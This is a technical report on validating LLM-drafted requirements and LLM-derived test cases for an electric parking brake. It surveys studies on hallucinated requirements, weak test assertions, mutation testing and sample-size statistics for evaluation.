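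The first error was to define requirements too early. The document called for broad needs, but in over half of 35 such answers the model wrote detailed "shall" statements without support. Asked for an "environmental" attribute, it specified temperatures from −20 °C to 60 °C, sandstorms, rain, snow and fog, while the experts had required compliance with environmental laws and treaties. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, since "environmental" can refer to the weather or to protecting nature. Such a specific list can also hide an omission, because readers may assume that anything not on it doesn't matter.

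The second fault was unsupported numbers. The experts capped the price of one vehicle at $0.6 million, while the model wrote $383 million, more than 600 times as much. In a separate answer, the model put the total cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, less than a tenth of its price for one vehicle. Both answers had the correct format, including the budget year, which makes such numbers look carefully chosen.

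The third was overspecification, in which the model added plausible requirements that nobody had asked for. For example, it wrote a logistics requirement that the vehicle operate for a set number of hours without resupply, using a number it had generated itself.

These results come from one fictional vehicle, and the people who classified the faults knew that a model had written the text. The cost questions were also unfair in one respect, because the prompts asked for an answer "based on the information provided" but the background description contained no cost data. A human expert could not have answered from it either, but a good engineer would have said so. The brake team should tell the model to leave a value open when no passage supplies it, and should still check for unsupported numbers in case the model fills one in anyway.

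### Clear wording and unsupported content

In a separate experiment, Dąbrowski and colleagues had five small open models write specifications from 90 reviews of mobile apps. The models, which included Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 Mini, had between 3.8 and 9 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were not tested on this task, so their good results on trace links are not evidence of how well they write specifications.

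One researcher scored the specifications from 1 to 5 on structure, completeness, fidelity, conciseness and clarity. Fidelity was how accurately a specification reflected the reviews, and fabricated requirements lowered the score. The overall average was 3.1.

The two best combinations of model and prompt, one with Llama 3 and one with Mistral, scored 5 for clarity but only 3 for fidelity. Phi-3 Mini, the smallest model, mostly scored 4 for fidelity and only 2 or 3 for clarity. A single evaluator's scores are too rough to rank the models, but they suggest that reviewers should not take clear writing as a sign that the content is supported, since a clumsy draft may be closer to its source than a polished one.

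### Useful drafts outside the agreed scope

Spijkman and colleagues tested requirements generation on real projects at fizor., a Dutch consultancy with about 50 employees that builds business applications on low-code platforms. These platforms let developers assemble much of the software from models instead of writing it by hand. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o the design document from each of four warehouse projects and used its first answer every time, without follow-up questions.

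The model wrote user stories, which are short requirements in the form "As a [user], I want [function] so that [reason]". It also wrote acceptance criteria, the detailed conditions the software must meet for a story to count as finished. People who worked on each project then judged the results.

On average, 74.6% of the ratings agreed that a user story was within the scope of the process, and the same share agreed that it could have gone into the specification as written. Raters judged about a quarter of the stories out of scope, and 40% in one project. Many of the rejected stories were sensible ideas that the client had not ordered. Such requirements are unnecessary, and they can cost money if a developer builds them.

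The acceptance criteria scored lower. Participants marked a criterion as correct if the project needed it and as relevant if it belonged to the user story. About 62% of the ratings were "correct" and 61% "relevant", but only 37% were both. For example, for a story about recording the cause of a defect, the model wrote that the cause must appear in repair reports. This was relevant but not correct, because the project had no repair reports. The share of "correct" ratings ranged from 43% in one project to 73% in another with the same prompts, so a company's average may not hold for its next project.

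Two of the study's authors were among the raters, and the survey recorded opinions about the text, not what happened when teams used it. It could not directly measure omissions because participants rated only what the model had written. One participant worried that the output might not cover the whole scope.

Participants also expected the checking to be tedious. The survey on acceptance criteria took 34 minutes on average for 15 user stories with four criteria each. At that pace, just ticking boxes for 100 stories would take nearly four hours, before correcting anything or asking the client. Even so, three quarters of participants said they would use AI for both kinds of text. They saw the drafts as a good starting point, which fits the results better than treating them as finished requirements.

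### Combining several runs

If one run leaves out a requirement, another may include it. Perez-Acuna and colleagues therefore pooled 24 runs for a logistics system in a car factory, using Llama 3.1, Qwen-2, Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo, and recovered all 72 valid security requirements in their reference set. The pool also contained 111 hallucinations, so a reviewer would have had to search through 183 candidates.

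To make the review easier, the researchers sorted the candidates by the number of runs that had produced them. This works because valid requirements recur across runs more often than invented ones. About 38 of the first 40 candidates were valid, as were about 51 of the first 72.

They also tried giving more weight to reliable models. If a run of a given model produces a share *t* of the valid requirements and a share *f* of the hallucinated ones, each vote from that model has a weight of ln[*t*(1 − *f*) / (*f*(1 − *t*))]. With *t* = 0.5, the weight is about 2.2 if *f* = 0.1 and about 1.1 if *f* = 0.25. The weighting raised the number of valid requirements among the first 72 candidates only slightly, from about 51 to between 53 and 54. It helped more further down the list, where many candidates came from only one run and simple counting cannot separate them. However, a team can calculate the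 weights only from a finished project in which experts have judged every candidate.

Sorting the candidates can mislead a reviewer who stops early. The first 40 are almost all valid, so the reviewer may conclude that the model is excellent, but 34 of the 72 valid requirements are further down the list. Valid requirements that only one run produced are near the bottom, among many of the hallucinations. Perez-Acuna and colleagues assume that missing a valid requirement is four times as bad as having to reject a false one. A team that agrees should plan to read well past the point where false requirements become more common.

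Finding all 72 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the reference set consists largely of what these runs produced. It excludes six more valid requirements that turned up only in other experiments with different prompts or set-ups. Counting those, the 24 runs found 72 of 78, or 92%.

The researchers expect the advantage of combining runs to last as models improve, though they have not tested it on the strongest current ones. The brake team could easily try it by running its generator several times with different models and comparing the results. But voting cannot recover a requirement that none of the runs produced. For example, every run could miss the case of a flat battery if the customer specification never mentions it.

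## Deriving test cases: errors and checks

If no run of the generator produces a requirement for a flat battery, nobody will derive a test for one either. The brake team's 400 test cases therefore start with every gap and wrong figure in the 200 requirements, and deriving them can add new errors. This happens even with a clear requirement, such as the corrected one for holding the car:

"When the driver has applied the parking brake, the brake shall limit the movement of the fully loaded vehicle to 10 mm in 30 minutes on slopes of up to 20%, facing uphill or downhill, at −30 °C to 50 °C."

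### From one requirement to a script

A tester first separates the sentence into its conditions, then chooses values for each. In boundary value analysis, testers concentrate on the ends of a range because faults often occur there, for instance where a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "at most".

| Part of the requirement | Values to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully loaded | The maximum permitted mass | A heavier car pulls harder |
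| Slopes of up to 20% | 20% | Gentler slopes pull less |
| Uphill or downhill | Both | The brake has to work in either direction |
| −30 °C to 50 °C | −30 °C and 50 °C | Cold and heat affect the motor differently |
| 10 mm in 30 minutes | Pass at 10 mm, fail at 11 mm | The limit itself is allowed |

One slope, two directions and two temperatures make four test cases. The wording of a limit matters at this step because words such as "within" and "between" can mislead. The requirements that He, Chen and Cao (2026) wrote for 30 small Java projects in *From What to How* therefore state whether each limit is inclusive.

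The tester then writes each case as a scenario. Many teams use Gherkin, a format that both people and test software can read:

```
Given a fully loaded car facing downhill on a 20% slope at -30 °C
And the driver has applied the parking brake
When 30 minutes have passed
Then the car has moved by no more than 10 mm
```

Finally, a programmer or an LLM writes the code behind each line, which operates the car or a simulator. The last line becomes an assertion, a check that makes the test fail if it is false. With positions in millimetres, it might be:

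```
assert abs(position_now - position_at_start) <= 10
```

An LLM can derive test cases from one prompt, but it may do much better in stages. Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, had models rewrite stock exchange rules as IF–THEN statements, checked the statements' grammar with ordinary software, and repaired or set aside any that were untestable. They then generated boundary values and test cases. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of generated tests that were right with the share of needed tests the method found.

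The scores measure agreement with tests that companies already use. The staged method averaged 91.7%, compared with 93.9% for experienced testers and 21.9% for GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 when they wrote tests directly from the rules. The staged method took 2.5 hours, including about an hour of expert review, while the testers took 5.7 hours. The method scored 92.7% on three sets of road traffic rules. Xue and colleagues had no access to the financial firms' software, so they could not count how many faults the tests would find.

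### Why the expected result is the hardest part

A tester can take most inputs straight from the requirement. The expected result is harder to derive, because someone has to know what a correct product would do. Testers call this the oracle problem, where the oracle is whatever decides if a test passes or fails.

The full-car test has an easy oracle because the requirement gives the 10 mm limit. Many of the other tests check smaller parts of the brake. A test of the control software alone can't measure how far a car rolls, so it needs an expected force. The requirement doesn't give the 3,850 newtons calculated earlier for a 20% slope, so someone has to work that out. If an LLM takes the figure from the control software instead, the test will pass even when the software is wrong.

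*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) found that models also guessed when they were given only the opening lines of a test and no details of the expected output. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a case in which the tests ran every statement of a program but contained no correct assertions.

A script can make the wrong comparison even when the expected result is right. Suppose the LLM leaves out `abs`, the function that removes the minus sign from a negative number. A car facing uphill rolls backwards, so its position falls. After it has rolled five metres, the script calculates −5,000, which is less than 10, and marks the test as passed. The two downhill tests still work, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

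For example, researchers at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Stuttgart generated tests for a system that detects a child left alone in a parked car (Zyberaj, Vintonyak and colleagues, 2026, *A Fully Automated, Deployment-Aware Testing Pipeline for IoT-Based Automotive Applications*). The system must contact emergency services autonomously if earlier warnings fail. In the script printed in the paper, the test itself triggers the call and then checks that it succeeded, so a system that never called anyone on its own could pass.

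Some generated tests check nothing. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), four models tried 14,320 times to write tests for single functions. About 90% of the results compiled and 80% ran, but some were placeholders whose only assertion was always true. A team that counts passing tests would count these placeholders as successes.

### Linking requirements to tests

A traceability matrix has a row for each requirement and a column for each test, with a tick where a test covers a requirement. An empty row shows a requirement without a test, and an empty column shows a test that covers no requirement, perhaps because the model invented the behaviour it checks.

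*AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Orimoloye and Reza, 2026) surveys 26 studies published up to 2025 and reports that none of the fully generative LLM systems produced a formal matrix of this kind. The gap is fairly easy to fill, because the brake application can put the requirement's number into every test it writes, and ordinary software can then build the matrix.

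Filling in the cells properly takes more care. In the child detection project, seven scenarios covered all nine functional requirements, so the matrix was complete. But three of the requirements (notifying carers, unlocking the doors and calling emergency services) were ticked for only one scenario, and the printed part of that scenario's script checks only the emergency call. For each tick, a more useful matrix would name the assertion that fails if the product breaks the requirement. If a reviewer cannot name one, the tick is not evidence that the requirement is tested.

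### Looking for missing cases

A negative case checks that the product does not do something it shouldn't. For example, a child left in the parked car might press the brake switch, and the brake should stay on. The holding requirement doesn't cover this, so the case needs its own requirement. Negative cases are therefore a good way to find missing requirements. For instance, asking what happens if the battery goes flat during the 30 minutes leads a tester to the requirement that all 200 drafts lacked.

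Boundary values can miss a dangerous case too. The range from −30 °C to 50 °C is for the outside air temperature, so all four tests could start with cold brakes. But after a long descent the brakes may be very hot, and the clamping force can fall as they cool. The requirement covers that situation, but nothing in its wording suggests it, so an engineer has to know how brakes behave to think of testing it.

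People overlook cases as well. Orimoloye and Reza describe an older language-processing tool, CiRA, that reproduced 71.8% of 578 manually written test cases at three companies and found 80 relevant ones that the testers had missed. It makes sense to have a model propose extra cases, as long as nobody treats its list as complete. The LLMs that He and colleagues tested often wrote near-duplicates and missed edge cases. In an airline booking project, one model wrote tests for confirmed and cancelled reservations but consistently missed pending ones.

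Combinations of conditions are a particular weakness. Suppose the brake may release only if the ignition is on *and* the driver is pressing the foot brake. One test with both conditions true and one with both false would cover each outcome and each value of each condition, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and". The tester also needs a case in which only the ignition is on and another in which only the foot brake is pressed.

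A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition affects the outcome by itself. Orimoloye and Reza report that in a comparison of six older models on 25 requirements, 97.0% of the tests ran. Average decision coverage, the share of outcomes tried, was 78.9%, but average MC/DC was only 43.9%. Newer models probably do better, but tests for rules with several conditions still deserve the closest review.

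### Reviewing the expected results

The reviewer should work out the expected result from the customer specification before looking at the model's answer. A reviewer who sees "2,340 newtons" first can easily find a reason to accept it, since it is the correct force for a 12% slope.

*Req2Road* (Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports how long such work took in a larger version of the child detection project. The last column applies those times to the brake, assuming each of the 400 test cases becomes one scenario with a script.

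| Review task | Time in the study | Parking brake |
|---|---|---|
| Check and correct scenarios | 1–5 minutes per requirement | 3–17 hours |
| Match scenarios to the vehicle's signals | 1–3 minutes per scenario | 7–20 hours |
| Adapt the code and check expected results | 5–20 minutes per scenario | 33–133 hours |

The total is between 43 and 170 hours, most of it spent on code and expected results. The times come from one project whose reviewers knew the system and could program, so a new team will probably be slower at first. The earlier estimate of 33 hours assumed five minutes per test, which is the bottom of the range for the last task alone.

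### Mutation testing

A team can use mutation testing to measure how well its tests find faults. Engineers or a program make many copies of the software, called mutants, each with one small fault, and run the tests on every mutant. If a test that passes on the original fails on a mutant, the tests have caught that fault.

Some changes make no difference to how the software behaves. No test can catch these equivalent mutants, so they don't count:

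mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants)

Suppose the team plants six faults in the brake's control software and runs the four holding tests, using the script without `abs`.

| Planted change | Result |
|---|---|
| The brake clamps for a 12% slope instead of 20% | Caught |
| The brake releases after 20 minutes | Caught |
| The motor stops too early below 0 °C | Caught |
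| The brake clamps too weakly when the car faces uphill | Missed, because the uphill tests cannot fail |
| The brake doesn't tighten again as hot parts cool | Missed, because every test starts with cold brakes |
| The software reads two sensors in the opposite order | Equivalent, because the brake behaves the same |

The mutation score is 3 / (6 − 1), or 60%. Adding `abs` raises it to 80%, and adding a test with hot brakes raises it to 100%. The two missed faults are more useful than the score because each leads to a defect in the tests.

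Running four half-hour tests on six versions would take 12 hours on a real car, so engineers normally use a simulator. They also have to decide which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original program, and no general procedure can do this for every program. The choice of faults also affects the result. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used fixed rules instead of an LLM to plant faults, so that the faults would be independent of the models it tested.

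Mutation testing treats the original software as correct, which is a serious limitation. If the requirement, the software and the tests all wrongly use a 12% slope, the tests can still score 100%.

### When one model writes the requirement and the test

A test can check a requirement only if the two can conflict. When an LLM derives tests from its own draft, a misreading such as the 12% slope ends up in both the requirement and the test, yet the documents look consistent, the matrix is complete and the tests pass.

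Suppose the model misreads the passages behind ten of the 200 requirements. If it derives the tests from the drafts, all ten misreadings can pass into the tests. If a second reader goes back to the customer specification and repeats a share *c* of the misreadings, 10*c* get through, which is one if *c* is 0.1 and five if *c* is 0.5. The value of a second reader depends on how often it and the model make the same mistake, as well as on how accurate each is.

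The best evidence comes from a closely related problem, in which an LLM derives tests from faulty code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They had an LLM write tests from each faulty version and ran them on both the faulty and the correct code. Depending on the project, 2.4–4.8% of the tests revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct version. Between 8% and 17% did the reverse, so they enforced the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

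The usual method of generating tests makes this worse because the LLM revises a test until it passes on the current code. A test that fails because of a real fault therefore looks like one that needs repair. After several later changes to the projects, 83–91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. A developer who corrected the fault would see a failing test and might suspect the correction.

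*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Given faulty code, models wrote slightly more tests that accepted the fault (3.84%) than tests that caught it (2.98%). Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to write more misleading tests from faulty code and more effective ones from correct code. This suggests that a stronger model may follow the code it is given more closely, whether that code is right or wrong.

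*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) is closer to the brake team's situation because it has an LLM write code from a task description and then write the tests. It warns that the code and tests can reflect the same wrong interpretation, especially if the description is ambiguous. These experiments concern software, and none had a model write an engineering requirement and then its tests. The mechanism is the same, but the percentages may not apply to the brake.

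### Keeping the two independent

The team can separate requirements from tests in several ways. The hours in this table are rough assumptions for the brake project.

| Arrangement | Cost | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The same model derives tests from the customer specification, without seeing the drafts | Longer prompts, and somebody has to link the tests to the requirements afterwards | The model misreads the passage the same way twice |
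| A different model derives the tests | A second application to validate and maintain | Both models share a wrong assumption |
| The model writes inputs and scripts, and an engineer writes the expected results | About 20 hours for 400 tests at three minutes each | The engineer misreads the specification, or the script compares wrongly |
| An engineer writes complete tests for the 30 most dangerous requirements | About 30 hours for 60 tests at half an hour each | Errors in the other 170 requirements |

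A variation that takes less effort is to remove the expected results from the generated tests and have a model regenerate them from the customer specification. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) used a similar technique, keeping a test's inputs and asking an LLM to write the expected result from the task description instead of the code. The brake team could compare the two sets of expected results and send only the disagreements to an engineer. If one set assumed a 12% slope and the other 20%, the comparison would make the difference obvious.

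Several models can also vote. If three models each misread 10% of passages and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will be wrong about the same passage only 2.8% of the time. If they all misread the same passages, the figure is 10%. Voting also removes correct ideas that only one model proposed. Xue and colleagues therefore used a two-out-of-three vote only to choose the basic concepts for their IF–THEN statements. For the statements' format and the rules for what makes them testable, they kept everything that any model proposed, because they were more worried about omissions.

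For the brake, it would be sensible to have engineers write the expected results for every test of a safety requirement and to use the automatic comparison for the rest. Neither method helps if the customer specification is ambiguous, because two careful readers may make the same wrong choice. In that case, the team has to ask the carmaker.

### What the published results measure

Many of the encouraging figures measure whether the tests run. In *Req2Road*, Zyberaj and colleagues turned 32 of 36 requirements (89%) into executable scenarios without changing the model's output. The other four needed corrections, mostly because of poorly specified edge cases or an "or" that didn't list every option. "Facing uphill or downhill" lists both options, but a reviewer should still check that the tests cover both.

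They also generated scripts from one, two or three requirements at a time. With three requirements, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini produced no fully correct script, while GPT-4.1 produced one within three attempts. This favours giving the model one requirement at a time. Generated test scripts also ran in a real car, where they turned on the heating, and the car's display showed the cabin temperature rising from 18 °C to 22 °C. They did not measure how many faults the tests would find, and they name incorrect expected results as a key risk.

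The August 2026 paper on the pipeline with the emergency-call script cites the same 32 of 36. Its own result was 14 out of 14, on requirements that the researchers had deliberately worded to avoid ambiguity. This result also measures execution, and it supports writing clear requirements more than it supports trusting the model with unclear ones.

He and colleagues gave seven models the requirements for their Java projects together with correct code, then measured the execution and code coverage of the resulting tests. With the best model, DeepSeek-R1, 99% of the tests compiled, and the correct code passed 95% of those. The tests ran 80% of the lines, the same coverage as tests written by people. When the model also received a written description of each test, the pass rate rose to 99%, which suggests that some of its own test designs had been wrong. The researchers did not calculate mutation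 scores, so the results do not show whether the model's tests were as good at finding faults as those written by people.

A different measure is the share of generated tests that engineers adopt. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at a large internet company that writes tests from a description of a user's actions and a recording of the resulting network traffic. In nine months it generated 3,196 tests, and engineers adopted 2,730 of them (85.4%). The rate varied a lot between business lines and was zero in one, where the software relied on message formats and delayed responses that the tool couldn't handle.

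Adoption shows that engineers found the tests worth keeping, but an adopted test can still have a weak assertion. In a separate trial on 51 scenarios, 42 generated tests fully matched the engineers' own versions. Eight more had the right steps but contained defects, and in six of those the defects were missing or incorrect assertions. For example, a test of a search for the game "Dota2" checked only that the list of results wasn't empty, whereas the engineer had also checked that the title contained "Dota2". Several teams reported that adopted tests had exposed real faults, but You and colleagues don't give a count.

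Figures for how many faults the tests find are much rarer. Orimoloye and Reza cite TestGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to write tests. Its tests covered 61.7% of the code but had a mutation score (the share of planted faults detected) of only 18.9%. The model is old, so its score is a poor guide to what a current one would achieve. Still, the gap between coverage and mutation score is a good reason for the brake team to plant faults in its own control software before relying on the 400 tests.

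## Validating the application before use

Planting faults in the brake's control software shows how good one batch of 400 tests is. Application validation, which Otten and colleagues call for but don't describe, estimates how good later batches will be. The table divides validation into eight steps and illustrates them with invented decisions for the brake team's requirements generator.

| Step | Parking brake |
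|---|---|
| Define the task and its limits | Draft system requirements from English customer specifications for electric parking brakes |
| Build a reference set | Experts list the requirements that specifications from finished projects call for |
| Choose error measures and thresholds | At 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of needed requirements missing and fewer than 1% of figures wrong |
| Repeat runs | Three runs per specification |
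| Test hard cases | Conflicting passages, lost tables, values the carmaker never gave |
| Pilot beside the existing process | Engineers write requirements the usual way while the generator drafts its own set |
| Record the release decision | Approved version and task, known weaknesses, and a fallback |
| Set triggers for revalidation | A new model version, prompt or kind of specification |

### Choosing which evaluations to run

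Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States offer a grid for planning this work in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*. They adapted it from a grid for evaluating reactor control rooms. Its four columns are stages in the life of an application: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying the system and monitoring it in use. Its three rows are verification, validation and benchmarking, which compares the application with other versions or products. Each of the twelve cells contains an automated method and a human one.

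The brake generator's team could fill the cell for validation at deployment with automated readiness tests and trials in which engineers use the application in their normal workflow. A team doesn't have to fill in every cell. Boring and colleagues favour a graded approach that matches effort to risk, so a minor update to a well-tested model may need only a few checks.

The grid is most useful for deciding when automated scoring isn't enough. Boring and colleagues want people to judge the output when there is no objective measure of correctness or completeness, when a plausible answer could hide a gap in the model's knowledge, and when a mistake could affect safety. Drafting brake requirements meets all three conditions. Boring and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that automated scores and human judgements sometimes disagreed in tests of a small language model that searches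 the US nuclear regulator's documents.

GAINE names types of methods but no specific measures or pass marks, and its two short examples can't show whether teams using it catch more failures. Official guidance is also unfinished. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method from NIST, the US standards institute, for organisations that want to build their own evaluations.

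### Setting the limits of the task

"Drafting requirements" is too broad a task to validate, because nobody could say which items belong in the test. The brake team might limit the generator to system requirements for electric parking brakes, drafted from customer specifications written as English text. That excludes hydraulic brakes, scanned drawings and control software.

The team should also exclude requirements that have no basis in the customer specification, such as the one for a flat battery, and name an engineer to derive them from the hazard analysis. Otherwise people could assume from a good test result that the generator covers them. The definition should also specify what happens to a document outside the limits. NASA's handbook suggests setting escalation rules, under which the application passes a doubtful case to a person or declines to answer.

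The team then freezes the configuration it will test. If someone improves the prompt halfway through testing, the results from before and after the change belong to different applications.

### Building the reference set

The baselines of finished projects are not a sufficient answer key, because they contain the mistakes and gaps of their time. Later change requests and complaints from the field are a good way to find what the original engineers missed. At least two experts who did not build the generator should separately list the requirements that each specification calls for, before seeing any generated draft. Where they still disagree after discussion, the reference set can accept both answers, since dropping such items would remove many of the hardest ones.

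The brake team also needs to keep some whole projects away from everyone who writes prompts. Splitting the items at random is not enough, because requirements from one project resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, describes this mistake in a test built from school mathematics questions. Qiu first divided the items within each difficulty level, and most of the original questions in one part had an easier or harder version in the other. This made little difference to the main result there, but a prompt that engineers have tuned on near-copies of the test items can look better than it is.

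Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, point out a further weakness in published examples. Their paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviews 14 works on using LLMs for assurance arguments, the kind of reasoning found in a safety case. Most of the works proposed that LLMs write parts of the argument or look for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail.

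Eight of the 14 papers tested how well this worked. Some tested the model on the notation for safety arguments, although the answers are in online manuals. Six checked whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one of these, an LLM looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of those written by people. But the examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so the models may have been reproducing text they were trained on. The examples were also small and academic, far simpler than the safety argument for a real aircraft.

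Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy" and that such tools remain experimental. Because their slides date from May 2025, the slides are poor evidence of what current models can do. Their criticism of the tests still applies, since a newer model has probably been trained on more of the published examples. Testing on unpublished specifications from the company's archive avoids most of this problem, provided the company has not supplied them to the model's developer for training.

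### An example with 13 NASA requirements

A September 2026 benchmark by Shefa and colleagues shows how such a test works and how easily its results can mislead. The benchmark covers checking requirements, not drafting them. Its 13 requirements come from a NASA design competition and are for a small robotic manipulator on the International Space Station.

Three members of the research team, two of them with decades of experience, separately judged each of the 13 requirements against seven of the INCOSE criteria, then discussed their differences and agreed on one set of answers. They recorded these in a grid with a row for each requirement and a column for each criterion, plus columns for "no issues" and "unsure of category". Of the grid's 117 cells, 30 (about 26%) contained an issue. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, each filled in the grid 100 times.

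In its median run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the issues and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound cells. The approximate counts, in whole cells, are as follows.

| | 30 cells with an issue | 87 sound cells |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 77 |

The model was right in 87 of 117 cells (74% accuracy). A program that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a bad measure when most items are sound, as they usually are in engineering. The share of issues found and the share of sound items wrongly flagged are much more informative, and a team should set a threshold for each.

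The highest median detection rate was 47%, with 24% of sound cells wrongly flagged. The abstract attributes the 47% to an Anthropic model, but the results section attributes it to OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 found 27% of the issues, GPT-5.4 40% and GPT-5.5 30%. Anthropic's models improved from 3% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 33% with Opus 4.7, apart from a drop of one issue between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

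Results also varied widely between runs. Opus 4.7 found 13% of the issues in its worst run and 50% in its best, so a team that ran it only once could have reached very different conclusions depending on the run. Lowering the temperature to zero did not solve this, as GPT-5.4 still found between 20% and 50% of the issues.

These results are limited by the small sample of 13 requirements. Some criteria were tested on very few cases, and the finding that Opus 4.7 always missed unnecessary requirements comes from a single case. All the models received the same simple prompt, with definitions but no worked examples, so a better application might get better results from the same model. The reference answers are also partly a matter of opinion. Another panel might have judged different requirements "complete" or "incomplete", which might have made some of the false flags correct.

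### Results with later models

The same team tested two later commercial models on the same 13 requirements, again using 100 runs (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026, in *MARQ*). They compared plain models with models that also received written expert rules for applying each criterion. The table gives medians from both studies.

| Model | Issues found | Sound cells wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
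| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 with expert rules | 83% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with expert rules | 90% | 41% |

The October study left out the "unsure" column, which nearly always stayed empty, so its false-flag rates are slightly higher. On the smaller grid, the 11% for Opus 4.7 would be about 13%. Even so, detection improved so much that the September figures are a poor guide to what a team could achieve today. Neither study includes the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since.

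The expert rules helped a great deal, but the test favored them because one researcher wrote them partly from the reasoning the experts had used to judge the same 13 requirements. Shefa and colleagues reply that the rules never mention the project and that their purpose is to reproduce an expert reading of the criteria. This is a reasonable aim for a company with house rules, but the test doesn't show how well the rules would work on new requirements. The brake team should therefore write its rules from one group of projects and test them on another.

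The totals also don't show that the kind of error changed. Without the rules, Opus 5 found both completeness issues but typically only one of the nine correctness issues. With the rules, it found all nine correctness issues but typically missed one of the completeness issues. A team that cares most about completeness issues needs a separate threshold for them.

### How many items are enough

Suppose the generator passes all *n* items in a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. This rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

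| Items without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that it meets the brake team's limit of 1% wrong figures, the application must therefore produce about 300 figures without a mistake. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000, and few companies could assemble that many independent items with agreed answers.

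When a test finds some failures, the uncertainty is often wider than people expect. Five failures in 100 items suggest a rate of 5%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. (The interval allows a 2.5% error probability at each end, while the 3/*n* rule puts all 5% at the upper end.) For 200 drafts, this means between about 3 and 23 wrong requirements. If a reviewer catches 80% of them, which is only an assumption, the baseline will contain between one and five.

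The common textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give 0.7% to 9.3%. If a test finds no failures, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the application were perfect. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

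Requiring a perfect score can also fail a good application by chance, a risk the team can reduce by testing more items and allowing a few omissions. A generator that omits 2% of needed requirements is well within the team's 5% limit, but it would complete a 59-item test without an omission only 30% of the time. Allowing up to four omissions in 181 items gives the same assurance that the omission rate is below 5%, and the same generator would pass about 70% of the time.

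The threshold may also be too strict for the technology. The best result Razinskas reported for ChatGPT covered 94% of a reference list, so it missed 6% and would fail the 5% limit. The team could then improve the generator, narrow its task or argue for a looser limit, but it should set any new limit before testing again on fresh items.

### Why repeated runs are not new items

It is tempting to reach 300 results by running 60 items five times. But if the generator misreads a table in one specification, it will probably misread it again, and the next four runs add little information. The number of independent items that a set of results is worth is roughly

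total results / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of results per item and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, models either passed all five runs or failed all five, and the median *ρ* was 0.744. At that value of *ρ*, the brake team's 300 results would be equivalent to about 75 independent items, and a clean result would support an upper bound of 4% instead of 1%. Unlimited runs of the 60 items would not be equivalent to more than 81 independent items.

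Zhou and colleagues recommend running each item two or three times and using the rest of the budget for new items. Their results come from code at a fairly low temperature, and drafted requirements may vary more from run to run. Repeated runs show how large that variation is. The brake team could count an item as failed if any of its three runs gives a wrong value for a figure that affects safety.

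Items from the same source also overlap. In a test by Qiu, a program generated mathematics questions by changing the details in templates. The standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 percentage points when 100 questions came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten questions each.

The effect was much weaker for software tasks from the same code repository, where *ρ* was typically about 0.034. But even a small *ρ* matters when the groups are large. If requirements within a project were only this similar, 300 requirements from three projects would be worth about 69 independent items, while 300 from 30 projects would be worth about 230. The brake team will learn more from ten requirements in each of many old projects than from every requirement in a few. For data grouped like this, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a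 statistical model that can also estimate how difficult each item is.

### Testing the hard cases

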